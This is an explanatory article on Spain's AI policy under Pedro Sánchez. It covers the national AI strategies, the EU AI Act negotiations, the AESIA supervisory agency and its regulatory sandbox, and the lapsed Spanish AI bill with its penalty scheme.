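# Pedro Sánchez, AI regulation and Spain's AI supervisory agency

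## National strategies, digital rights and the EU AI Act agreement, 2018 to 2024

Spain developed its policy on artificial intelligence under Pedro Sánchez, prime minister from June 2018 until his party lost the general election of 29 November 2026. His governments published two national AI strategies and a charter of digital rights, gave workers' representatives a right to information about algorithms, and chaired the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject. They also set up a supervisory agency, AESIA, in the Galician city of A Coruña, and funded supercomputers and Spanish-language models. These measures differ widely in legal force, from the non-binding charter to the AI Act, which allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

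### Sánchez and his digital ministers

Sánchez, born in Madrid in 1972, holds a doctorate in economics and joined the Spanish Socialist Workers' Party (PSOE) in 1993, according to the UN Global Compact's speaker profile, *H.E. Pedro Sánchez Pérez-Castejón*. He came to power through a no-confidence motion against the conservative Mariano Rajoy, according to The Straits Times' *Spain's Pedro Sanchez finally runs out of political lives* (2026). The Socialists finished second in the November 2026 election, and he gave up the party leadership the next day, according to Euronews' *Spain's Pedro Sánchez quits as Socialist leader after election loss* (2026). He and his ministers remain in office as caretakers until Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the conservative Popular Party takes over, according to Europa Press' *El BOE publica el cese de Sánchez y el Gobierno al completo* (2026).

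Nadia Calviño, the economy minister, added digital transformation to her portfolio in 2020 and kept it until the reshuffle of November 2023, a few weeks before she left the government to run the European Investment Bank. Carme Artigas, a data entrepreneur, worked under her, becoming Spain's first secretary of state for digitalisation and AI in January 2020 and later negotiating the AI Act. José Luis Escrivá took over digital policy in the 2023 reshuffle as head of a separate ministry. When he moved to the Bank of Spain in September 2024, Óscar López, until then Sánchez's chief of staff, replaced him.

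### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies directly in every member state and classifies AI systems mainly by their use. It bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour and then treating them worse for it in an unrelated part of life. High-risk systems are legal but heavily regulated. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must manage the risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation, make human oversight possible and complete a conformity assessment before the product goes on sale. A third group of systems is mainly subject to disclosure rules, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Systems in the lowest tier, such as ordinary spam filters, face almost no new obligations.

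General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, do not fit well into rules based on how AI is used, so the Act covers them in a separate chapter. Their developers must document the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training content. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total computation) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

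Enforcement follows the same division. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models through its AI Office, and national market surveillance authorities check most other systems. A Spanish authority can therefore investigate a recruitment tool used in Seville, while the Commission supervises the language model it is built on.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans applied from 2 February 2025. Duties for general-purpose models followed on 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for each government to name its authorities and set penalties. Most remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, were due to apply from 2 August 2027. An amending package, the Digital Omnibus, later changed some of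 these dates.

### Two plans, a charter and one binding clause

Sánchez presented the Spain Digital 2025 agenda in July 2020. It contained about fifty measures under ten headings, from 5G coverage to digital skills, and the government hoped for some €70 billion of public and private investment by 2022. Its one verifiable target on AI was for a quarter of Spanish companies to be using AI and big data within five years. The agenda committed ministries politically but created no duties for companies or rights for citizens.

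The first National AI Strategy, which Sánchez presented in December 2020, had the same legal status and a clearer budget, €600 million of public money for 2021 to 2023. It covered research, skills, data infrastructure, adoption by companies and public bodies, and an ethical framework. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's press note *El Gobierno aprueba la Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024) later described the €600 million as already "mobilised", which does not necessarily mean spent, but the money did support real projects. The second strategy, the ministry's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), lists 18 in energy, worth about €25 million, and another 25 in the environment and rural areas, worth €69 million. Their subjects include irrigation, crop yields and the siting of solar panels and wind turbines. As a grant programme, the first strategy bound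 only those who accepted its grants.

The Charter of Digital Rights of July 2021 used more ambitious language. Its section on AI sets out a right not to suffer discrimination through AI-based decisions and calls for systems that people can audit, trace and understand. It also says that people may request human intervention and challenge automated decisions that affect them personally or financially. Much of this resembles what the AI Act later required of high-risk systems. But the charter had no legal force of its own. Someone whose loan application was rejected by an algorithm could not sue under it and would have had to rely on the EU's data protection regulation, which already restricted decisions made by machine alone.

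The charter's most visible effect may have been abroad. Spain promoted a regional counterpart, and in March 2023 the leaders of the Ibero-American countries adopted a Charter of Principles and Rights in Digital Environments at their summit in Santo Domingo. That text is also non-binding, so Spain gave Latin American legislatures a vocabulary and a list of concerns that they could choose whether to write into law.

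The one enforceable early measure was Law 12/2021, known as the Rider Law, which came out of a dispute about food delivery. It began as a decree in May 2021 after a deal between the government, unions and employers. The law is famous for presuming that couriers who work for delivery platforms are employees, but it also added a paragraph to Article 64 of the Workers' Statute that applies to any company with a works council, not only delivery platforms. The company must inform the council of the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms or AI systems, including those used for profiling, that affect decisions on working conditions, hiring or dismissal.

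The right gives workers' representatives information but no veto over the system, and the text does not mention source code. Workers in a firm without elected representatives gain little from it. Still, it was enforceable in 2021, three years before the AI Act entered into force, by a labour inspectorate that already existed.

### The 2023 Council presidency

Spain took over the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU, the body in which national governments negotiate legislation, on 1 July 2023. The Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the governments had agreed their common position in December 2022 under the Czech presidency, and the European Parliament had adopted its own in June 2023. The three institutions now had to agree on a single text. Artigas led the negotiations for the Council, and Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led for Parliament. Commissioner Thierry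 Breton also took part. The last session opened on 6 December and ended late on 8 December, after roughly 36 hours of talks.

Biometric identification was one of the two hardest points to negotiate. Parliament wanted a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, while the governments wanted their police to be able to use it. The compromise bans police use except for three purposes: searching for victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, preventing a specific and serious threat such as a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally give permission first. Civil liberties groups objected that such exceptions would make the cameras permanent. Their objection is hard to dismiss, because police have to install the equipment before they can use it in an emergency.

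The other issue was general-purpose models, on which the presidency faced opposition from within the Council. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper against binding rules for foundation models, the large models on which other applications run. They proposed codes of conduct instead, partly because they were worried about European developers such as the French company Mistral. Parliament would not accept a law that left ChatGPT's underlying model to self-regulation. The agreement kept binding duties at two levels, with the heavier set reserved for the most powerful models and some relief for open-source ones.

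As Council president, Spain negotiated for all the EU governments rather than for itself, so the concessions were the Council's. The Council conceded bans on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses, and on the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases. It also agreed that public bodies and some private ones must assess the effect on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. In exchange, it kept the police exceptions and a broad exclusion for national security and defence, so on balance the governments did more to protect their security services than to protect their companies.

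In his foreword to the 2024 strategy of the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, Escrivá says only that the regulation was agreed during the Spanish presidency, which gives Spain about the right amount of credit. Despite resistance from three of the largest member states, Artigas closed a deal that could easily have been delayed until after the European elections of June 2024. But the Commission designed the risk tiers, and the December agreement was political and still lacked a finished legal text. The Belgian presidency completed the text and won the support of every government in February 2024.

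### Money for a language

Negotiating the Act gave Spain a say in how others build AI. The industrial half of its policy aimed to give Spain AI of its own, and the argument for it rested on the Spanish language. Developers train the leading models mostly on English, so Spain had grounds to complain, as well as a potential market of nearly 600 million Spanish speakers. Spain had run a plan for language technologies since 2015, before Sánchez took office, and his ministers greatly expanded it, at least on paper.

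In March 2022 the cabinet approved a strategic project for the "new language economy", one of several such projects (PERTE, in the Spanish acronym) under Spain's EU-funded recovery plan. The project's presentation, *PERTE Nueva Economía de la Lengua* (Gobierno de España, 2022), puts planned public investment at €1.1 billion and includes a breakdown.

| Heading | Planned public investment (€ million) |
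|---|---|
| Teaching Spanish, and teaching in Spanish, worldwide | 474 |
| AI in Spanish | 334 |
| Science in Spanish | 128 |
| Text collections and an observatory of Spanish | 97 |
| Cultural industries | 67 |

AI made up less than a third of a programme that the government often presented as being about AI. One project, Spanish education abroad, was to receive €346 million, more than the entire AI heading. According to Invest in Spain's *Spain to promote use of Spanish in technology*, ministers also hoped to attract €1 billion of private money and reserved at least €30 million for Spain's other official languages.

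It is hard to establish how much of this funding arrived. In September 2024 a citizen used the transparency law to request the programme's calls for funding, the sums awarded and the number of beneficiaries. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital replied at the end of January 2025 with its *Resolución por la que se admite parcialmente a solicitud de acceso* (2025). Officials explained that the programme had no budget of its own and that each participating body paid for its projects from its own funds. They listed what the digital ministry had financed but declined to cover other ministries, because that information was still being prepared. The directorate for AI therefore could not produce a total nearly three years after the programme's launch.

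The list gives only two amounts, €4 million to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center for language models and €1.45 million for a portal of Spanish terminology. Contemporary reports give some of the others. The Royal Spanish Academy got €5 million for a project on correct Spanish in AI systems, according to ESMARTCITY (2022). Calviño promised €25 million to a centre for Spanish at the University of Salamanca, according to The Diplomat in Spain's *Calviño anuncia 25 millones de euros para el Centro Internacional del Español* (2022). The state's share of a language project in La Rioja was €20.8 million of €44.67 million, according to Radio Haro's *Los gobiernos de España y La Rioja establecen un calendario de acciones* (2023).

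These five items total about €56 million, or 5% of the headline €1.1 billion. This is a minimum, and probably well below the actual total, because it leaves out grants for Catalan, Basque, Galician and Valencian technology, university chairs and everything the other ministries did. Some of the support was in repayable loans, which the standard indicators of recovery spending do not capture, according to Funcas (2026), the research foundation of the Spanish savings banks. Funcas adds that the three public sources on these strategic projects differ in scope and in how often officials update them. Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether Spain spent the €1.1 billion.

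### The 2024 strategy, ALIA and MareNostrum 5

In May 2024 Escrivá's ministry introduced a second AI strategy, for 2024 and 2025. It had three aims: building capacity (computing, data centres, language models and skills), spreading AI through public administration and smaller companies, and promoting transparent and "humanistic" AI, a task it gave mainly to AESIA. In its press note, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced €1.5 billion on top of the earlier €600 million, most of it from the EU recovery plan. European money was especially useful to a minority government that, as The Straits Times notes, failed to pass a new budget in its final term.

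Most of the new money was for business. The ministry assigned €300 million to consultancy vouchers for small firms, €350 million to an existing scheme that subsidises their digital tools, and €400 million to a fund for companies that develop AI. Training and scholarships were to get €160 million, and supercomputing €90 million. The strategy set aside far less for the models that made headlines, with about €3.5 million for collecting text and about €3 million for specialised models. These figures exclude computing time on a public machine, which is a large subsidy.

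The Barcelona Supercomputing Center builds those models, an open family called ALIA that covers Spanish and the co-official languages. According to the strategy, Spanish usually makes up less than 5% of the training data of large models, and the aim for ALIA was to exceed 20%. The plan included models of 7, 22, 40 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and eventually one of 170 billion. Base models were due in the third quarter of 2024 and versions that follow instructions in the fourth. AESIA was to validate and supervise the results, an odd position for a regulator that also belonged to the group of institutions responsible for developing the models.

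The Barcelona centre delivered part of what was planned. It released small models of 2 and 7 billion parameters, under the name Salamandra, in October 2024, close to schedule. ALIA-40B followed in January 2025, when the 70-billion-parameter model was still only a plan. Anyone can download these models, which makes them useful to Spanish universities and public offices with documents they would rather not send to an American company. The models were never close to matching the best commercial ones, which would hardly have been possible with budgets in the single-digit millions.

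The hardware is the strongest item on the list. MareNostrum 5, the Barcelona centre's supercomputer, cost €151 million and opened at the end of 2023. It reached about 312 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand million million calculations per second), against 13.9 for its predecessor, and ranked eighth in the world that November. The strategy added an AI upgrade, priced at between €55 million and €90 million, that was planned to raise capacity above 450 petaflops in 2025. It also backed Barcelona's application to host one of the EU's "AI Factories", computing centres open to start-ups and researchers. Barcelona was among the first seven winners in December 2024, and Spain later bid for a much larger "gigafactory".

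The ministry's press note promised companies 20% of MareNostrum 5, but in the strategy itself 20% is a maximum, with no minimum. According to the strategy, new European rules would let companies use up to 20% of the large European supercomputers, including MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. The Barcelona centre had previously worked almost entirely for researchers, and the ministry budgeted about €10 million for the secure environments and support teams that companies would need.

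## The supervisory agency and the regulatory sandbox, 2021 to 2026

The 2024 strategy gave most of the responsibility for keeping AI trustworthy to AESIA, which started work in A Coruña in June of that year. Parliament had authorised the agency in December 2021, when the AI Act was still a Commission proposal, so Spain began building a supervisor before the rules it would enforce were settled. Spain also started its regulatory sandbox before the rules were settled. The sandbox was a supervised scheme in which companies tried out the Act's requirements on real products.

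### How A Coruña got an AI agency

Creating AESIA took two laws and a decree. The budget law for 2022, Law 22/2021, only authorised the government to promote a law to create the agency. Law 28/2022, on start-ups, then provided for it, and in August 2023 the cabinet approved its statute, *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), published in the official gazette (BOE). Ministers had ordered urgent processing of the text in June, and by August they were a caretaker government after an inconclusive election in July. The preamble gives the draft AI Act as the main reason for the urgency, since the act would require every member state to choose a "national supervisory authority".

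The cabinet had already chosen A Coruña to host the agency on 5 December 2022. Under a decree of March 2022, cities could compete to host new state bodies, and an advisory commission assessed their bids before the cabinet decided. A Coruña's rivals included Granada. One criterion was a suitable building with equipment, and the city council offered La Terraza, in the Méndez Núñez gardens by the port.

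Because AESIA would be based in Galicia, many of its first employees would have to leave existing posts and move there, according to its founding plan, the *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024). The plan called for incentives for these employees and budgeted about €281,000 for relocation in 2024.

### A regulator inside a ministry

AESIA's statute covers much more than supervision. Article 10 lists twelve areas of responsibility, and checking that AI systems comply with the law is eleventh. The earlier ones include test schemes, voluntary certification, training, market stimulation and help with running public AI programmes. The agency may also inspect and penalise where European law provides for it. But the health ministry and the medicines agency keep their powers over medical devices, and the labour inspectorate keeps its powers over workplaces.

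The agency belongs to the digital ministry, and the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is automatically its president. Its governing council has nine members: the president, the director, four officials from the same ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and an outside expert. The digital ministry therefore has five of the nine votes even without the director, who reports to the president. The council appoints and can dismiss the director on the president's proposal.

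Article 23 of the statute, which covers the director, sets no term of office and lists no grounds for dismissal. AESIA's plan mentions a five-year term, but a planning document gives the director weak protection. By contrast, the head of the Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) needs ratification by a committee of Congress, serves five years and can be dismissed only on grounds listed in law.

Critics argue that AESIA is too close to the government it may have to supervise. The agency's plan includes binding reports on whether public bodies may start or keep using an AI system. If the director ordered the digital ministry to switch off one of its own AI systems, the ruling would go against the director's immediate superior. That superior could, without breaking any rule, call a council meeting at forty-eight hours' notice and propose a new director.

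The government's answer is in Article 8, which promises "technical independence" and "full autonomy" in the agency's work. According to the plan, a state agency has more freedom to manage its affairs than an ordinary department, in return for stricter checks on results. A control commission must also verify that AESIA acts impartially, although the commission's three members come from the governing council, on the president's proposal. But Article 8 bases technical independence on the staff's training, professionalism and ethics, which gives them little protection when a minister puts pressure on them.

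How much this matters depends on whom AESIA is supervising. For a private company that sells recruitment software, a regulator under a ministry is not unusual, and Spain's medicines agency works in much the same way. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially, but does not require a separate body outside government. The criticism is much stronger for AI that the state itself uses. The 2024 plan describes a larger council with seats for five more ministries, including the interior ministry, which runs the national police. That would weaken the digital ministry's majority, but it would also give a seat to another ministry that AESIA is likely to supervise.

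Unless Feijóo's incoming government amends the statute, its secretary of state will become AESIA's president on taking office and can then propose a new director.

### Forty-one posts and a long list of duties

The founding plan provided for 23 people in the agency's first year and 41 from 2024. The supervision unit was to begin with a head, one technical specialist and a secretary, who would have to design the Spanish supervision programme, investigate suspected breaches and coordinate the other authorities. The plan also made AESIA responsible for handling complaints from the public, running an AI safety institute, giving judges technical advice and running a national certification centre, a workload that even 41 people would struggle to handle. Through the centre, the agency would certify some of the systems that it later had to police.

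The planners expected to spend about €1.45 million in the rest of 2023. For 2024 they estimated €2.51 million for staff and €2.49 million for everything else, including nearly €1.2 million for studies and technical work. The 2024 total is exactly the €5 million that the 2023 budget law had set aside for AI supervision, so the planners probably fitted their estimates to the money available. Under the statute, the ministry covers AESIA's costs until Parliament approves a budget for the agency. The failure to pass a new budget after 2023 therefore left AESIA financially dependent on the ministry too.

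The government presented the agency in A Coruña in June 2024, eight months before the first EU bans were due to apply. The next steps listed in La Moncloa's slides for the event, *AESIA*, included hiring enough civil servants and specialists to reach a "critical mass".

AESIA's best-documented work since then is advice. It published sixteen guides to the AI Act in December 2025, and in September 2026 it received officials from Poland and Lithuania who came to learn how Spain was applying the Act and organising supervision (Código Cero, *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania*, 2026). The visit was part of a project that the Commission had picked from more than 300 applications to its programme of technical support for national administrations. This is some evidence that other governments find Spain's early start useful, though the project's stated aim is better implementation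 in "Poland, Lithuania and Spain", so Spain is also receiving help. AESIA's power to fine depended on the AI bill that the government sent to Congress in May 2026.

In a September 2026 interview, Alberto Gago, the agency's director, said that AI is not "desbocada" (runaway) but needs more transparency and responsibility (Europa Press, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté "desbocada"*, 2026). He wants deployment to follow three principles: sense (knowing what the system is for), safety and sustainability. Developers' warnings did not worry him much, he said, because a human always decides whether to deploy a system (La Región, *El director de la Aesia rechaza que la IA esté hoy “desbocada”*, 2026).

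That is weak reassurance, because a person who approves a system may have little idea what it will do days later, especially if it can act through other software. The AI Act goes further than Gago's formula, since it requires people to be able to oversee a high-risk system while it is in use as well as before its release. He is more convincing when he says that companies must accept the consequences if their products damage health or fundamental rights. Gago also said that Spain was "on the right path" and praised the government's role in creating AESIA and the European rules. He may well believe this, but the government he was praising appoints him.

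### How the sandbox worked

On 8 November 2023, the cabinet approved Royal Decree 817/2023, which set the rules for the sandbox. EU negotiators were still working on the AI Act (esmartcity.es, 2023), so the decree took its requirements from a draft. Companies and public bodies established in Spain could apply if they provided an AI system, or if they used one and applied together with its provider. The decree covered high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models.

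The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) announced the first call for applications on 20 December 2024, more than a year after the decree, and its terms were narrower than the decree's. Only twelve systems could take part, all of them high-risk, according to the law firm ECIJA's *Nota informativa IA Sandbox 2024* (2024), and a provider and the users of its system counted as a single participant. The deadline was extended by a week to 30 January 2025, and 44 applications had arrived by then.

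Officials scored the applications and chose the best two in each sector, to get experience with as many kinds of high-risk AI as possible. Machinery and in vitro diagnostics got only one each. The provisional selection appears in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (3 April 2025).

| Sector | Participant | What the system does |
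|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores borrowers from their bank transactions |
| Essential services | A Galician computing research centre | Processes transcripts of emergency calls to 112 |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds on video |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants on the InfoJobs site |
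| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with company projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents in transport networks |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in electricity distribution |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Answers operators' questions about instructions |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps treat sleep problems with wearable sensors |
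| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of diabetes and obesity |

It is a good list for testing the Act because it includes real products from both small and large firms. The Airbus assistant even runs on Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model outside AESIA's authority. However, the seven sectors did not include migration control or the courts, public functions where a bad system can do people serious harm and they cannot choose another provider.

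Participants got training, free consultancy and access to a group of technical advisers. They had to work through the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including automatic logs, instructions for users, accuracy and security. They then assessed their own compliance and drew up a plan to monitor the product once it was on the market.

The decree gave participants modest legal protection. It provided for confidentiality, but they remained liable for damage they caused through their own fault, and data protection law applied in full. The final AI Act gives companies in later sandboxes more protection by exempting them from fines under the Act for what happens there, provided they follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The Spanish pilot hardly needed this exemption, because the duties it tested did not yet apply to anyone.

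### One credit-scoring system

Dedomena's product uses a person's bank transactions to estimate how likely they are to repay a loan. The Act treats such systems as high-risk because a bad score can keep someone from getting credit. The application got 77 points in the provisional ranking of the Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial. On 24 April 2025 the secretary of state, María González Veracruz, signed the final decision admitting it as one of the two best in its sector. Her post also made her president of AESIA, so she both chose the participants and headed the agency that would later supervise them.

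The programme had three phases. In the first, advisers trained the company in its obligations. In the second, they analysed the system with its developers and adapted it. In the third, the company got help with demonstrating compliance. The second phase can be difficult for a credit scorer. Bank transactions can reveal union dues, church donations or spending on medicines, and the developer has to find out whether the model penalises people for any of these, even if the data has no field for religion or health. A loan officer must also understand the score well enough to overrule it, which is hard if the explanation is a list of two hundred weighted variables.

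The sandbox closed on 12 June 2026 with a ceremony in Madrid, where eleven of the twelve systems received diplomas. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a press note from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, does not identify the system that failed to finish or explain why. It also contains no results for individual products, so a bank considering Dedomena's software cannot learn from it what the company had to change.

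### Sixteen guides

The main product of the sandbox is the set of 16 guides that Óscar López, the digital minister, announced on 11 December 2025. Two are introductions, and thirteen cover particular duties, which according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) include human oversight, logging, cybersecurity and reporting serious incidents. The last explains how to use checklists that let a company measure its own compliance and plan what to fix. According to Inside Privacy's *Spain Issues Guidance Under the EU AI Act*, AESIA at first published everything in Spanish only. This limited the guides' use in the rest of Europe.

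The guides are probably more useful to a small company than anything else AESIA has done. The Act requires training data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but a start-up with six engineers cannot easily turn that into a list of tasks, and the European standards that should do so were not ready. AESIA (2025) describes the guides as the result of the "work, learning and experience" of the sandbox, and firms that never took part can also use them.

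It is harder to judge how much the participants contributed to the guides. AESIA's statute already referred to "operational guides" in August 2023, long before any company had joined, and the agency published the finished set halfway through the pilot, six months before it closed. The ministry says the sandbox "developed and improved" them. Some of the content must therefore predate the sandbox experience it supposedly came from, although companies that struggled with a draft could still have made it much better.

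The rest of the evidence for success also comes from the government. González Veracruz said at the closing event that the project had shown it was possible to innovate while regulating, but a trial with eleven volunteers who had free consultants cannot show that. The participants had won their places in a competition partly on the quality of their applications, so they were likely to cope better than the average firm. In its announcement, the ministry gave no figure for hours spent or for what compliance would cost without help. It also called the scheme the first AI sandbox in Europe, but Norway's data protection authority has run one since 2021 and publishes a report on each project, including the legal problems that came up. The Spanish scheme can fairly be called the first in the EU built around the AI Act.

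The long delay solved the problem of testing companies against a draft. When they started, in April 2025, the Act had been in force for eight months, and their advisers could work from the final text. The core duties for high-risk systems had in any case changed little in the negotiations. The draft and the final law differed most on general-purpose models, which the first call excluded.

Developments after the final text were more of a problem. AESIA's *Guía introductoria al Reglamento de IA* (2025) already included a warning that the agency would revise it once the EU had adopted the Digital Omnibus, and negotiators reached a political agreement on that package five months later. The guides are also non-binding, and another country's authority can interpret the same article differently. Once European standards exist, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the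 requirements they cover. Completing AESIA's checklists does not give a company that presumption, and it may have to go through its paperwork again.

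## The AI bill and the power to impose fines, 2025 to 2026

Spain missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its authorities and setting penalties. It had tried to do both with one law, the Organic Bill for the Good Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence, without which AESIA could not fine anyone.

### From urgent draft to dissolved parliament

The cabinet approved a first draft on 11 March 2025 and promised to use the urgent procedure, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno da luz verde al anteproyecto de ley* (2025). That left less than five months for consultation, a second cabinet vote and approval by both houses of parliament. The second cabinet vote came on 26 May 2026, more than fourteen months after the first. Congress published the text on 12 June, sent it to the economy committee and gave the parties until 30 June to propose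 amendments.

Sánchez then dissolved parliament in early October for the November election, as Diario de Yucatán's *Pedro Sánchez disuelve el Parlamento y convoca a elecciones en España* (2026) reported. Unfinished legislation lapses when parliament is dissolved. *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), from the Spanish transparency foundation Civio, counted 89 government bills and 220 other proposals that lapsed. Any that are revived must start again from the beginning. The AI bill almost certainly lapsed too, because it had been in Congress for less than four months, including the summer recess, and parts of it needed an absolute majority there. A caretaker government cannot send bills to parliament, so any new government bill will have to come from Feijóo's cabinet.

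The lapsed text is still Spain's most detailed plan for enforcing the Act and the obvious starting point for the next attempt.

### Who would supervise what

The Act lets a country divide supervision among several bodies, and Spain divided it among many. The first version of the bill, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *Anteproyecto de Ley para el buen uso y la gobernanza*, and the final one, the Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), assign most areas to the same bodies but differ on policing, elections and biometrics.

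| Use of AI | 2025 draft | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, critical infrastructure, most essential services | AESIA | AESIA |
| Biometric identification by private companies | AESIA | AEPD |
| Migration and border control | AEPD | AEPD |
| Policing | AEPD | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Courts | General Council of the Judiciary | General Council of the Judiciary |
| Elections | Central Electoral Board | AESIA |
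| Credit scoring by financial firms | Bank of Spain and the securities regulator | Bank of Spain and the securities regulator |
| Pricing of life and health insurance | Insurance directorate | Insurance directorate |
| Machinery, toys, medical devices | Existing product regulators | Existing product regulators |

AESIA would also be responsible for whatever the bill does not assign to another authority. A credit-scoring product like Dedomena's, from the sandbox, would come under the Bank of Spain when a bank used it, but probably under AESIA when the lender was outside the central bank's remit. For such overlaps, the bill provides for a joint committee, chaired by AESIA, whose decisions would not bind the judicial council or the independent authorities.

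The scheme excludes general-purpose models because the Commission supervises them. The bill's article on scope still lists their developers, but none of the offences covers the developers' duties under the Act's rules on these models.

Policing is the odd entry in the table. For police, border, court and election systems, the Act requires a supervisor with the independence of a data protection authority. AESIA, with a secretary of state as its president, lacks that independence. The 2025 draft assigned police systems to the AEPD, which has it, but the final bill moved them to the General Council of the Judiciary, which governs Spain's judges. The council's independence from the interior ministry is a real advantage, but it mainly handles judges' careers and discipline and would have had to learn how to inspect police software.

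For elections, the government instead planned to make AESIA independent. The bill would have given ministers six months to propose a new legal basis for the agency, with a fixed term for its directors, listed grounds for dismissal and a ban on instructions from any public or private body. AESIA could not have supervised AI used in elections until that reform was in force. The agency's 2023 statute lacks these protections, and by proposing them the government in effect admitted that the statute's critics had a point. With the bill gone, the director still has none of them.

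### What changed between the two texts

The 2025 draft contained a chapter on live facial recognition by the police. An administrative court would rule on each request within 48 hours, the lack of a ruling would count as refusal, and a permit would last at most a month before renewal. The 2026 bill drops the chapter but keeps penalties for scanning a public place without authorisation. It no longer specifies which court can give that authorisation.

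Under the Act, police may use live facial recognition only where national law provides for it in detail. Under the text sent to Congress, Spanish police therefore could not have used it lawfully until parliament passed another law. The government did not explain this consequence in the preamble. It may have wanted that result, or it may have planned to regulate the matter elsewhere.

The government also softened the penalties. The bill drops the draft's minimum fines, as well as its rules that made repeat offences more serious and calculated a subsidiary's fine on the turnover of its whole corporate group. The draft required the authority to withdraw or disconnect a system that had caused a serious incident, such as a death, but the bill only allows it to do so.

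Fines for unlabelled deepfakes attracted much of the publicity in March 2025, when Óscar López warned that AI could be used to spread lies and attack democracy. The duty to label deepfakes comes from the AI Act. The draft classed a breach as serious, with a fine of between €500,000 and €7.5 million, or between 1% and 2% of worldwide turnover for larger companies. The 2026 bill still classes it as serious but removes the minimum fine and caps the percentage at 1%. For a media group with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the possible fine falls from between €20 million and €40 million to a maximum of €20 million.

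The 2026 bill also contains a drafting error. Paragraph 2 of Article 50 of the Act separately requires developers of image and text generators to mark their output so that software can detect it. The 2025 draft cited that paragraph correctly, but the 2026 bill cites paragraph 1, which requires telling people that they are talking to a machine. Spanish courts read penalty clauses strictly, so a company's lawyers could have used the mistake in its defence.

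### What a company could have paid

The bill uses the Act's maximum fine for a prohibited practice, which is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones, including start-ups.

Below that level, the bill is milder than the Act. The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% for most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems. The bill keeps that ceiling only for failing to report a serious incident. It sets a limit of €7.5 million or 1%, the Act's ceiling for giving misleading information to the authorities, for nearly all other breaches involving high-risk systems. These include missing human oversight and skipping the conformity assessment.

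Suppose that a company with a turnover of €2 billion and a start-up with a turnover of €2 million commit the same breaches.

| Breach | Limit for the large company | Limit for the start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI to read employees' emotions (prohibited) | €140 million (7%) | €140,000 (7%) |
| Not reporting a serious incident | €60 million (3%) | €60,000 (3%) |
| Selling a hiring tool without a conformity assessment | €20 million (1%) | €20,000 (1%) |

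The percentage sets the limit in every case here because it is higher than the fixed sum for the large company and much lower for the start-up. Without the special rule, the start-up could in theory be fined €35 million, more than seventeen times its turnover.

These are maximums. A company could cut its fine by a quarter if it admitted responsibility and by another quarter if it paid early, and both reductions together would bring the €140 million down to €70 million. A company that admitted a minor breach and corrected it in time would get a formal warning, which the authority would not publish.

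Mild penalties are defensible in the first years of a complicated law, especially when the technical standards are late. The argument is weaker for the large company, which risks €20 million under the Spanish bill if it sells its hiring tool without a conformity assessment, but €60 million in a country that uses the Act's full ceiling.

### Can AESIA fine anyone now?

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (September 2026) wrongly says that AESIA has had full power since August 2025 to impose fines of up to €35 million. The date probably comes from the Act's chapter on penalties, which began to apply on 2 August 2025. In its press note on the first draft, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital announced that the authorities could punish prohibited practices from that day, but it added in the same sentence that they would do so under the penalties in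 the draft, which never became law.

Under Spanish law, only an act of parliament can define an administrative offence and set its punishment, a rule the government cites in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026). The AI Act does not satisfy this rule, because it requires member states to lay down the penalties. AESIA's statute mentions a power to penalise, but it is only a government decree. AESIA therefore could not lawfully have fined a company under the AI Act by December 2026.

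Without the law, the agency can still publish guidance, train officials, advise companies and check whether systems comply. It can tell a company that its product breaks the rules, but it can't force the company to comply. The bill would have made refusing an inspection an offence, so a company that turns inspectors away now risks no fine under the Act. An order to take a system off the market would also be open to challenge, because the bill was supposed to designate AESIA as a market surveillance authority.

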